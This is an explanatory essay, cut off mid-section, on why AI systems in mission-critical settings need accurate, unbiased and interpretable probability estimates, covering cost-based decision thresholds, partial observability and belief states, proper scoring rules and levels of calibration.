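# Reliable probability estimates as a condition for trusting AI decisions in mission-critical settings

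## The claim that decisions need reliable probabilities

Many AI systems report a probability estimate, which is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an event is, given what the system has observed. A person or another program then uses the estimate to make a decision. Some AI researchers hold that these decisions deserve trust only if the estimates are accurate, unbiased and interpretable, especially where mistakes have serious consequences.

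### Stopping a turbine

Suppose a program monitors a turbine in a power station. It takes in temperatures, vibration and running hours, and reports the chance that the turbine will fail within the next week. An operator can stop the turbine for inspection or let it run. A needless stop causes a loss of one unit, a missed failure causes a loss of 19, and the other two outcomes cause no loss.

| | Turbine would fail | Turbine would keep working |
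|---|---|---|
| Stop it | 0 | 1 |
| Let it run | 19 | 0 |

Each entry is a loss, the cost of taking a given action when a given outcome occurs. The operator does not know which column applies and so cannot just read off the cheaper action. What the operator can do is weight each loss by the probability of its outcome and add up the results. The sum is the expected loss of the action, roughly the average it would cost over many weeks like this one. Write p for the probability of failure, c for the cost of a needless stop and m for the cost of a missed failure. Then:

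- the expected loss of stopping is (1 − p) × c
- the expected loss of running is p × m

Stopping is the better choice when (1 − p) × c is smaller than p × m, which is the same as p > c/(c + m). The value c/(c + m) is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting. With c = 1 and m = 19, it is 1/20, or 5%. At an estimate of 2%, the expected loss is 0.38 from running and 0.98 from stopping, so the turbine should run. At 10%, the expected loss is 1.9 from running and 0.9 from stopping, so the operator should stop, even though nine out of ten turbines stopped at that level would have kept running without trouble.

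Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general rule of choosing whatever has the lowest expected cost, even if that means acting as though an improbable event will happen. A bank can therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Elkan's threshold also allows correct decisions to have a cost. An inspection takes the turbine out of service whether or not it finds a fault, so a justified stop should arguably cost one unit too. This would move the threshold from 1/20 to 1/19, about 5.3%. Multiplying all the losses by the same amount does not change the threshold.

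The same ratio applies outside power stations. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses it as a rule for approving manufacturing capability, with c as the cost of a false rejection and m as the cost of a false acceptance. In *A Benchmark of Causal vs. Correlation AI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025), a missed machine failure costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, which puts the threshold just under 2% if correct calls cost nothing. Programs that sort cases into "will fail" and "will not fail" usually default to a threshold of 50%. A turbine operator using that default would let a machine run at an estimated 40% chance of failure, with an expected loss of 7.6, compared with 0.6 for stopping it.

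A verdict of "probably fine", with no number attached, is a poor guide to decisions. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2024) gives the example of a program that looks for disease in eye scans. A doctor would likely treat a patient with a 0.1% chance of disease differently from one with a 30% chance, but the program would classify neither as diseased.

Before the monitor reports anything, the operator may know the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in the whole population. Sometimes the base rate is close to the threshold. *IDA2016Challenge* (2016), failure data that the truck maker Scania released for a competition, sets the cost of a needless workshop check at 10 and the cost of a missed fault in the air pressure system at 500. The threshold is therefore 10/510, or 1.96%. Of the 60,000 trucks in the training data, 1,000 had the fault, a base rate of 1.67%. A mechanic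 who knew only that rate should check none of them, since skipping a truck costs 8.33 on average and checking it costs 9.83. A small error in the base rate could reverse this decision. Estimates for individual trucks greatly reduce the cost by identifying the few worth checking. The winning entry made 542 needless checks and missed 9 faults among 16,000 test trucks, for a total cost of 9,920, or about 0.62 per truck.

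The turbine estimate has to include "within the next week", because a 5% probability of failure has no definite meaning without a time period. In *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment*, Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass (2026) define the quantity they want as the probability of at least one failure between now and a fixed horizon, given the current sensor readings and operating context. They note that a short horizon can make predictions unstable, while a long one can make them hard to use in planning maintenance.

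### What "mission-critical" covers

The researchers who make this claim apply it to mission-critical tasks. According to *Mission Critical*, an explanatory page from the engineering association IEEE, the term began in aerospace and defence and covers anything whose failure would stop an operation from reaching its core objective. The US standards institute NIST, in its *mission critical* entry, uses the term for information systems whose loss or misuse would have a "debilitating impact on the mission of an agency".

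Sun, Hu and Ye (2025), in *Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring*, give examples closer to the turbine: airliners, ambulances, drones, and the heart-lung machines used in cardiac surgery, which suffer an electrical failure in about 1 of every 1,000 cases. During the mission, someone must decide whether to abort based on signals that may be false. A simple threshold is not enough for this decision, because turning back takes time and the system can fail on the way. Even in the simplest version of their model, aborting is the best choice only while the probability of a defect lies inside an interval that ends below 1, so an operator who is certain of a defect may do better to continue. The c/(c + m) formula fits a single choice between two actions with fixed losses. Longer sequences of decisions need more calculation, though they still start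 from a probability.

These definitions are mostly about a system that stops working. The claim about probabilities is about decisions that turn out wrong, so "mission-critical" has a looser meaning there. One example is choosing sites for electric-car charging stations, where a bad choice is awkward to undo even though it breaks nothing. A definition that covers all these cases is that a setting is mission-critical if errors are costly, are hard to reverse, or stop the whole operation.

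### The argument

*BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) opens with the best-known version of the claim: "Accurate, interpretable, and unbiased probabilistic estimation is crucial" to AI systems in mission-critical tasks that require trustworthy decisions. Such systems, it argues, often have only partial observations, and logic alone can't derive a definite decision from them. *ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three adjectives, calls such estimates "essential for trustworthy outcomes", and names emergency response and infrastructure planning as settings that need them. Both papers present methods for getting better probabilities from large language models.

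Spelled out, the argument has four premises.

1. AI systems often have only partial observations, meaning information that is compatible with more than one state of the world.
2. No certain answer follows from such information.
3. The choice of action must therefore rest on a probability.
4. A wrong probability leads to wrong actions, or to losses that nobody expected.

The conclusion is that the probability must be reliable if anyone is to trust the decision.

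Real power plants fit the opening premises well. Strategic Power Systems' *Predictive Analytics for Thermal Power Plants* (2023) describes a project for the US Department of Energy in which engineers trained models on the failure histories of more than a thousand generating units. Units with similar descriptions still failed in different patterns. One model's first guess at the major system behind a unit's next failure was right 48% of the time, and for the exact component the figure was 13%. The project's advisers, mostly from companies that run such plants, warned the team to watch for false alarms because the output would be probabilities.

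The last premise covers two kinds of harm, wrong actions and wrong budgets, and the turbine example shows both. Suppose the monitor reports a 2% risk of failure for a set of turbines, and 8% of them go on to fail. The operator lets them run at an average loss of 1.52 each, when stopping them would have cost 0.92. If the monitor instead reports 1% and 4% fail, the operator is right to let them run, because both figures are below the threshold. But anyone who budgeted for the reported risk expected to lose 0.19 per turbine and will lose 0.76, four times as much.

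Feng and colleagues use their charging-station example to argue that a system can't just rank cases from most to least likely and leave out the probabilities. When a planner must choose several sites at once under constraints, a program searches for the combination with the highest total probability, and a ranking doesn't provide totals. If the constraints leave two options, the planner might have to choose between the sites ranked first and fourth and those ranked second and third. With estimates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the first pair has the higher total, 1.3 to 1.1. With estimates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, the second pair has the higher total, 1.5 to 1.0, even though the ranking is the same.

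This is a good argument, but neither paper tests the premise. In their decision experiments, both teams choose the more probable of two outcomes, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. A system that reported 51% where 95% was correct would still pass. The results in *BIRD* also show that better probability estimates don't always lead to better choices. On a set of everyday reasoning problems, *BIRD* tested whether the probabilities reflected human judgments about which of two conditions supports an outcome more strongly. With the Llama 2 model, its method scored 0.59 out of 1, against 0.29 for probabilities that the same model gave after step-by-step reasoning. But when the task on the same problems was to pick the right outcome, step-by-step reasoning scored 93.8% and *BIRD*'s method 89.0%. With the newer Llama 3.1, *BIRD*'s method did better on both tasks. The exact number probably matters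 least in an equal-stakes choice between two options, so these results are weak evidence about a turbine with a threshold of 5%.

The claim makes reliable probabilities a necessary condition for trust, but not necessarily a sufficient one. Qiu and colleagues present their system as a support for decisions and advise against letting it decide alone. They ask for human oversight in high-stakes use and want the system to answer "unknown" readily.

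### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone disputes that observations are often partial, or that certainty is then out of reach. People disagree about whether decisions therefore need a probability. Many working systems never compute one. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (Li, Beck and colleagues, 2026) reports that most warning methods for bridges compare a single measured indicator with a fixed limit. It proposes replacing this limit with a threshold on the predicted risk of failure, which a program would reset as the data and the costs of closing the bridge change. Some critics object instead that the evidence may be too thin to support any single number, and that the system should then report a range of probabilities or a set of possible outcomes.

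The premise that wrong probabilities do damage is also contested. The operator stops the turbine whether the estimate is 30% or the correct 60%. Even a distorted score can be a sound basis for action if someone chooses the cut-off by testing it on past cases. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that usually rank cases correctly but tend to give probabilities that are too extreme. This method needs a good ranking and past cases that resemble the new ones, and it is an open question how often both are available in mission-critical work.

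In the conclusion, "reliable" means accurate, unbiased, and interpretable, and an estimate can have one of these properties without the others. Estimates are accurate when they match observed frequencies, so that about 5% of the turbines given a 5% chance of failure do fail, and when they are higher for the turbines that fail than for those that do not. They are unbiased when they are not consistently too high or too low, whether overall, for a particular group of cases, or because of how someone phrased the question. They are interpretable when the person who must act on them can tell which event each estimate refers to, what information went into it, and how the system arrived at it.

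## Why partial observation rules out certain answers

Suppose the vibration reading from a turbine goes up. The cause may be a cracked blade, in which case the operator should stop the machine, or a loose sensor mount, in which case the machine can keep running. If the monitor receives identical readings in both cases, it will give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in one of them.

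In general, suppose two states of the world, s₁ and s₂, produce the same observation o but require different answers. A fixed rule assigns one answer to each observation, so its answer to o is wrong in at least one of the two states. A more sophisticated rule or a faster computer would not help, because the input is the same in both states.

Choosing at random doesn't remove the error either. A rule that outputs "stop" with probability r is wrong with probability 1 − r when the blade is cracked and with probability r when the mount is loose, so the two error rates add up to 1 for any r.

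Memory helps to the extent that it adds information to the current observation. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building where many places look alike. A robot that reacts only to its latest view does the same thing in all of them, while one that remembers its route can tell some of them apart. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which two identical-looking states need different moves. Even random moves eventually bring an agent there to its goal, because a wrong move only delays it, but a turbine operator may not get a second try. If two states can produce the same complete history of readings, the proof applies to that history just as it did to a single reading.

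### The minimum error rate

How often a rule must err depends on how the possible states divide behind each observation. Write q for the probability of the event given the observation; for the turbine, that is the probability of failure given the current readings. A program that answers "it will fail" is wrong with probability 1 − q, and one that answers "it will not" is wrong with probability q. The better answer is the more probable one, and it is wrong with probability min(q, 1 − q), the smaller of the two numbers. Over all cases, the minimum error rate is

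E[min(q, 1 − q)]

where E is the average over observations, weighted by how often each occurs. Statisticians call this the Bayes error. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, derives the general version for any set of actions and payoffs. The overall average splits into a separate term for each observation, so no policy can beat one that picks the best action for each observation on its own.

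The minimum error rate is zero only if q, the probability of failure given the observation, is 0 or 1 for every observation that occurs. Suppose a turbine's vibration is normal in 90% of weeks and high in the other 10%, and the chance of failure is 2% in a normal week and 30% in a high-vibration week. The minimum error rate is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 4.8%.

That figure is also the base rate of failure, so a program that ignored the sensor and always answered "it will not fail" would be wrong just as often. The sensor is still useful because a missed failure carries a loss of 19 and a needless stop a loss of only 1. Without the sensor, an operator faces a 4.8% risk of failure, just under the 5% threshold for stopping, so they let every turbine run and lose 0.91 per turbine on average. With the sensor, they stop the turbines that vibrate heavily, and the average loss falls to 0.41.

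### More data or another sensor

These figures assume that someone knows both values of q exactly. In practice engineers estimate them from records, which may be few. If three of ten turbines with high vibration failed, 30% is a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points. With ten thousand records the standard error is about half a point. But however many records they collect, a turbine with high vibration still has a 30% chance of failing, and the monitor still can't identify which of these turbines will fail.

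Uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge is usually called epistemic, and uncertainty that comes from chance is called aleatoric. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with coins. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so does someone who has no idea how the coin is biased. The difference doesn't matter if they are forced to make a single bet right away, but it does if they can toss the coin a few times first. The second person can learn about the bias from those tosses, while the first already knows the coin is fair and has nothing to learn from them.

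Adding a sensor moves the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose engineers fit a thermometer to the turbine's bearing. A third of the turbines with high vibration have a hot bearing, and 84% of those fail, compared with 3% of those with a cool bearing. The average failure rate for turbines with high vibration is still 30%, but the minimum error rate across all turbines drops from 4.8% to about 2.5%, because the uncertainty that seemed due to chance came partly from a missing measurement. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw the same conclusion from two groups of data points that overlap on one feature but separate completely once a second is added. They regard both kinds of uncertainty as relative to the features, the possible outcomes, the class of models and the distribution of cases. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) also notes that a richer model can explain variation that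 a simpler one treats as irreducible noise.

An extra feature can't raise the minimum error rate, since a rule need not use it, but it can make an individual case less certain. In an example from *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, a home has almost no chance of selling based on its known features. Adding the fact that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue moves the chance towards 50%. Extra features also make a model harder to fit. Fewer past turbines match a given vibration and temperature than match the vibration alone, so the engineers need more records to estimate each q equally well.

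Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that whether more data removes it depends on where the data come from. Young's construction has two places. Outcomes at the first are fair coin flips, while every outcome at the second equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1. All the training data come from the first place, but the question is about the second. A million more records from the first place would leave the uncertainty unchanged, while a single observation from the second would remove it completely.

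Suppose a turbine operator has records only from mild climates and wants to know whether a certain design survives desert heat. More records from mild climates won't answer the question, but one trial in the desert might. If a small share of the records do come from the desert, more data will eventually settle it, but Young shows that the number of records needed grows as that share shrinks. When one record in a thousand is relevant, a few hundred records provide almost no information about desert heat. An operator who hears that a model "needs more data" should ask what kind of data it needs.

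### Belief states and the tiger problem

So far the system has made one observation and one decision. Many systems observe, act and observe again, and the standard model for them is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of:

- a set of possible states and a set of actions
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action
- a reward for each action in each state
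- a set of observations, and the probability of each one given the action and the state it led to

The agent never sees the state. It keeps a belief state instead, which is a probability for each state given everything it has done and observed. After each step it revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule. If b(s) is the old probability of state s, a the action and o the new observation, the new probability of state s′ is

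b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum is the probability that the action took the agent to a given state. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues apply the rule to a row of four squares with a goal on the third. The agent recognises the goal when it stands there but can't tell the other squares apart. When it tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes west, and if it runs into a wall it stays put. At first the agent gives each of squares 1, 2 and 4 a probability of one third. It tries to move east and doesn't see the goal, so the probabilities become 10%, 45% and 45%. After a second attempt without seeing the goal, they are 10%, 16% and 74%, so the agent is fairly sure that it is on the last square, even though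 all the squares it has seen look the same.

A correctly computed belief state contains everything from the past that is useful for the next decision. The most probable state alone is not enough, because a lost agent may do better to look for a landmark than to act on its best guess.

The best-known example in the same paper is the tiger problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. It gains 10 points for opening the door with the reward, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door, and loses 1 each time it listens. When it listens, it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. Suppose the agent can also walk away with no gain or loss, which the original problem doesn't allow.

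The agent starts at 50% for each door. Hearing the tiger on the left raises its probability for the left to 85%. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or −6.5, so the agent shouldn't open it even though the tiger is probably on the left. If the agent listens again and hears the tiger on the left, the probability rises to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), about 97%, and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. If the second sound comes from the right, the agent is back at 50%. Opening a door is better than walking away when the probability that it is safe is above 100/110, or 90.9%, a threshold of the same kind as the turbine's 5%.

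This reasoning depends on the agent knowing how accurate its hearing is. Suppose there is time to listen only once, and the agent believes its hearing is 95% accurate when it is really 85%. It expects to gain 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5, from opening the other door, but on average it loses 6.5, not counting the penalty for listening. An agent that knew its true accuracy would not have opened the door. If there were time for a second hearing, and it agreed with the first, the overconfident agent would expect to gain about 9.7 from opening and would actually average 6.7. Opening the door would then be the right choice, though the agent would still overestimate the gain. Kaelbling and colleagues state explicitly that belief states give the true probabilities because the agent computes them from a correct model of its observations and of the world.

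Even with correct probabilities, no algorithm can compute an optimal policy for every POMDP, as Badings and colleagues point out. Limiting the agent's memory makes the problem solvable but may produce a worse policy.

### The objection from McCarthy and Hayes

Feng and colleagues cite a founding paper of logic-based AI, *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* by McCarthy and Hayes (1969), for the premise that partial observations rule out deductive decisions. The paper supports that premise, but it is poor support for the step from there to numerical probabilities.

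McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that acts only on strategies it can prove will work. In one of their examples, someone looks up a phone number and dials it, and if the other person is at home, the two should end up in conversation. But the page may be missing from the phone book, the company may have printed the wrong number, the line may be dead, or the other person may suddenly have fallen ill. A programmer can add a condition to exclude each of these failures, but can then think of more. The program's information is always compatible with a call that fails, so it can never prove that the call will succeed.

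Their remedy was a logic that included the words "normally" and "probably". If dialling normally leads to a conversation, and the program knows nothing to the contrary, it may conclude, without using any numbers, that dialling will probably lead to one this time. They warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

They also agreed that the system would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events, but raised two objections to attaching a probability to every sentence. First, it wasn't clear how to do this for sentences about "all" or "some" things in a way that matches how strongly people believe them. Second, the information needed to assign the numbers is "not ordinarily available", so a formalism that required them would be "epistemologically inadequate", meaning that people couldn't use it in practice to express the facts they actually have.

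In reply, *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985) argued that AI did not need its many other schemes for handling uncertainty, and that rules about what is normally true make better sense as statements of probability. *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems* (Henrion, 1986) called the charge that probability is epistemologically inadequate largely misplaced. In the tiger problem, a purely verbal scheme leaves out the difference between one hearing and two. The tiger is "probably" on the left in both cases, but the agent should walk away after one hearing and open the door after two.

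This answers the case for doing without numbers better than the worry about where they come from. *Probability Estimation in face of Irrelevant Information* (Grove and Koller, 1991) addresses the practical side of that worry. In its example, an agent that delivers packages needs to estimate the probability of heavy traffic, given everything it knows. If that includes the exact date and time, no past case matches, so the agent can't estimate the probability by counting. The proposed method tests statistically whether a detail, such as the day of the week, makes any difference to the event. If it seems not to, the method pools past cases that differ in that detail. In a simulation with five groups that had the same probability and 200 cases each, the method wrongly kept the groups separate less than 5% of the time.

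Pooling needs past cases, and sometimes there are none. Badings and colleagues describe a car whose mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg. They see no logical justification for assigning probabilities to the values in that range, because nothing suggests that one is more likely than another. *BIRD* works around a similar lack of data by having a language model grade an outcome on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The researchers then convert the grades into training values by hand, with "unlikely" set at 20%. So the second objection of McCarthy and Hayes still has some force, but it is more a reason to doubt particular numbers, and to report a range when data are scarce, than a reason to decide without numbers.

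### Asking, waiting and playing safe

Besides reporting a probability, a system that can't be certain could gather more information, take an action that is safe in every possible state, or abstain and leave the decision to someone else. Simeone treats abstention and safe actions as additional actions with their own payoffs, and Kaelbling and colleagues treat ways of gathering information, such as looking and listening, the same way. On this view, the system has more actions available but still has to choose among them.

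Gathering information is worthwhile when it improves the decision by more than the penalty for gathering it. In the tiger problem with the option of walking away, a single hearing is worth nothing, since the agent will walk away whatever it hears. Two hearings agree 74.5% of the time, and opening the door they indicate then has an expected reward of 6.7, so the pair is worth about 5, against a total penalty of 2. If the penalty for each hearing were 3 instead of 1, the agent should leave without listening.

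By the same calculation, the turbine's vibration sensor reduces the average loss by 0.50 per turbine each week, and the bearing thermometer reduces it by a further 0.03. But the thermometer nearly halves the minimum error rate, while the vibration sensor leaves it unchanged, so anyone who chose between them by error rate would buy the wrong one. The right choice depends on both the losses and the probabilities associated with each reading.

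A safe action may also be a poor one. Walking away from the tiger guarantees a result of 0, but listening twice and opening a door only if the sounds agree gains about 3 on average. Whether safety is worth giving up that average gain depends, again, on how accurate the hearing is.

Suppose the monitor can also abstain by passing the turbine to an engineer who always makes the right call, at a fixed loss of 0.3. Letting the turbine run has an expected loss of 19p, and stopping it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Calling the engineer is therefore best when p is between 1.6% and 70%. Below that range it is best to let the turbine run, and above it, to stop the turbine. The option to abstain replaces one threshold with two, and the monitor needs a probability to choose among the three actions. In practice, abstaining also carries some of the risk of letting the turbine run, because it keeps running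 while the engineer is on the way.

Some choices need no probability. If one action is at least as good as every other in every possible state, the agent can take it without knowing which state is real. An operator whose turbine is already stopped for cleaning may as well inspect the blades. If information is free and the decision can wait, it makes sense to look first. A decision maker who cares only about the worst possible outcome needs a list of possible states but not their probabilities, though such worst-case rules can be very cautious. In the tiger problem, an agent following this rule would never open a door, no matter how many times it heard sounds from the same one.

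Other systems appear to work without a probability because someone used one earlier, when designing them. Kaelbling and colleagues show that when the tiger problem repeats indefinitely and the agent cannot leave, the optimal policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard on one side two more times than on the other, then open the opposite door. An agent can follow this rule by counting, without calculating a probability. But a lead of two is only right if the agent's hearing is 85% accurate. At 65%, it must wait for a lead of five. The fixed limits on many bridge and machine alarms may have been set in a similar way. Whoever set the limit had to judge, well or badly, how likely a failure was on either side of it.

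### When observations come from a selection

An agent that counts carefully can still get a probability wrong if its decisions affect what it observes. In an example from Grove and Koller, the delivery agent usually walks on days with a baseball game, and it finds out about the traffic only when it drives. Traffic is heavier on game days, so the agent's records make the roads look clearer than they are. Suppose there is a game on 20% of days, with heavy traffic on 80% of those days and on 30% of the others. The true rate of heavy traffic is 40%, but an agent that always walks on game days will record 30%, and more driving won't correct the error.

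A condition that Grove and Koller call independent observability prevents this. It requires that what the agent gets to learn not depend on the state of the world or on the agent's decision.

Medical tests often break the condition, because doctors order them for patients who look ill. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients who look ill have a certain disease, as do 18 of 900 who look well, and that doctors test only those who look ill. A program that learns from the test results, with no record of how the patients looked, will estimate a 40% chance of disease for anybody, although the rate is 5.8% among all patients and 2% among those who look well. A program that counts every untested patient as healthy will underestimate the overall rate at 4%. Recording how the patients looked would correct the estimates for those who look ill, but the program would still have no test results for the rest, which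 is Young's problem of data from the wrong place.

A good warning system can make its own records misleading. If the operator stops every turbine with high vibration, nobody finds out which of them would have failed that week. The failure rate in the remaining records is 2% instead of 4.8%, and engineers who use them to build the next monitor may conclude that turbines rarely fail.

The remedy is to observe some cases at random. Doctors could test a random 100 of the 900 patients who look well. They would find about two with the disease, which suggests about 18 in the whole group, though an estimate from two cases is rough. This is harder to justify for turbines, because letting a machine with high vibration run just to see what happens has an expected loss of 5.7, compared with 0.7 for stopping it.

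## Accurate estimates: scoring, calibration and testing

A single outcome can refute a probability estimate only if the estimate was exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the monitor gives a turbine a 5% chance of failing within the week, and the turbine fails. The estimate could still have been right, because one in twenty turbines given that estimate should fail. If the turbine had kept working, that wouldn't have shown the estimate was right either, since estimates of 1% and 30% are also consistent with a working turbine.

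Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that records contain only outcomes, never the true probability of a case. Testers cannot compare an estimate with the true probability directly, so they compare many estimates with many outcomes. If 1,000 turbines each have an estimated 5% chance of failing, and they fail independently, about 50 should fail, and the count should land between 37 and 63 about 95% of the time. A count of 100 would show that the estimates were too low overall, but not which ones were wrong.

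### Proper scoring rules

Counting failures is enough when every turbine has the same estimate. When estimates vary from case to case, testers can use a scoring rule, which turns each pair of estimate and outcome into a penalty and averages the penalties. The best-known rule dates from 1950, when the meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, recount. Write y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score of n estimates is

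(1/n) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

and lower is better. An estimate of 10% adds 0.81 to the sum if the turbine fails and 0.01 if it keeps working.

To see why honesty pays, take one case with true probability q and a reported estimate p. The penalty is (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q). The other term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so reporting q gives the lowest expected score. If the true probability is 10%, reporting 10% gives an expected score of 0.09, while reporting either 0% or 20% gives 0.10.

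A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. Many natural-looking penalties are not proper. Suppose a power company scored forecasters by the absolute difference between p and y. At a true probability of 10%, the expected penalty would be 0.18 for a report of 10% but only 0.10 for a report of 0%, so a forecaster would do best to report 0% for every turbine with a risk below one half. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, consider propriety essential for evaluating forecasts. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy, who later doubted that programs could attach a number to every sentence, first stated the idea clearly in 1956.

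Engineers can also use a strictly proper score to train a model. Minimising the score over enough data pushes the model's estimates towards the true probabilities. They most often use the logarithmic score, which for an estimate p is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Minimising it is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting statistical models.

The two scores differ most for estimates near 0 or 1. If a turbine fails after an estimate of 1%, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is 4.6. If the estimate was 0.01%, the Brier penalty is still just under 1, but the logarithmic penalty doubles to 9.2, and if the estimate was 0, the logarithmic penalty is infinite. This matters for rare events. If the true risk is 0.1% and a monitor reports 0.01%, the tenfold error raises the expected Brier score by less than 0.1% and the expected logarithmic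 score by about 18%.

All strictly proper scores rank the true probabilities best, but they can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Suppose the true risk is 10%, one monitor reports 1% and another reports 20%. Lower scores are better here, and the report of 1% has the better average Brier score (0.098 against 0.100), while the report of 20% has the better average logarithmic score (0.36 against 0.47). For an operator who should stop the turbine whenever the risk exceeds 5%, the logarithmic score gives the more useful ranking, because only the report of 20% would lead the operator to stop.

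This is because every proper score amounts to a weighted average of losses in two-action decisions like the turbine's, over all thresholds. The Brier score weights the thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that evaluators must choose the score to suit the application.

Brier scores from different populations are not comparable, because the term q(1 − q) depends on the cases. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) reports simulations in which the true risks were known. Estimates that were all 10 percentage points too high had a median score of 0.064 in the "osteo prediction" simulation, while perfect estimates had a median score of 0.168 in the "smoke prediction" simulation. Someone who compared the two scores would pick the biased model. Hoessly also warns against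 assuming that a perfect model would score 0. That score requires every estimate to be 0 or 1 and to match the outcome, which in most settings suggests overfitting or a mistake in the data.

### Calibration and its four levels

A score combines everything about the estimates into one number. Calibration is narrower: it is agreement between estimates and observed frequencies. A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if

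P(y = 1 | p = v) = v

for every value v that it reports. Among all turbines with an estimate of 5%, for example, 5% fail.

Calibration is a weaker condition than p = q in every case. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% while another calibrated forecaster puts it at 30%. This is possible because they group tomorrow with different sets of days, and each figure is the frequency of rain in its own set.

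The definition is also only one of several. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), a guide for developers of medical risk models, distinguishes four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average estimate equals the overall event rate |
| Weak | Estimates are also neither too extreme nor too moderate on the whole |
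| Moderate | Among cases with the same estimate, the event rate equals that estimate |
| Strong | The event rate equals the estimate for every combination of input values |

Mean calibration is easy to check and achieve. A monitor that gave high failure probabilities to sound turbines and low ones to failing turbines would still pass if its average estimate matched the overall failure rate.

To check weak calibration, a statistician converts each estimate to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fits a straight line that predicts the log odds of the event from this value. The slope should be 1. A slope below 1 means the estimates are too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. This is typical of a model that has fitted the noise in its training data. The statistician also fits the intercept with the slope held at 1, and it should be 0. A negative intercept means the estimates are too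 high overall.

Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for coronary artery disease. Its developers used data from 5,677 patients at 18 European and American centres, and other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. In that test, the calibration slope was 0.63 and the calibration intercept was −1.04. If the estimates only needed a uniform shift in log odds, patients with an estimated risk of 50% would have an actual risk of about 26%.

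A model's estimates can be wrong even when the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. Suppose a model gives estimates of 30%, 50% and 70% to three groups of equal size, and the event rates are 35%, 40% and 75%. The fitted line has the right slope and intercept because the errors balance, but the middle estimate is 10 points too high. Only a check of moderate calibration would find this, usually by drawing a smooth curve of the observed event rate against the estimate and seeing how far it strays from the diagonal. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without. At the turbines' base rate of 4.8% a week, 200 failures would take more than 4,000 turbine-weeks to collect. With less data, they consider it defensible to check only the slope and intercept.

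They advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which many medical papers use, because it sorts patients into arbitrary risk groups and produces a p-value that does not show the size or direction of any miscalibration. The test also often misses miscalibration.

Moderate calibration is the formal definition above, and "calibration" without a qualifier means this level from here on. Strong calibration requires the estimate to match the observed rate for every combination of inputs. For example, 30% of turbines with high vibration fail, but the rate is 84% for those with a hot bearing and only 3% for those with a cool one. A model that receives the bearing temperature but ignores it, and gives all of these turbines 30%, can be moderately calibrated but not strongly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian. Calibration within chosen groups falls between the moderate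 and strong levels and is part of the question of bias.

### What calibration leaves out

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and almost useless. Consider 1,000 cases with a base rate of 10%, so that 100 of them have the event, and three forecasters:

- A gives every case an estimate of 10%.
- B gives 200 cases 40% and the other 800 cases 2.5%. The event happens in 80 of the 200 and 20 of the 800, so B is right about both groups.
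- C sorts the cases into the same two groups, but gives them 80% and 1%.

The Brier score separates their strengths and weaknesses. Collect the cases with the same estimate into a group k, and write nₖ for the number of cases in it, pₖ for their estimate and oₖ for the share with the event. With ō for the base rate, the score splits exactly into three parts:

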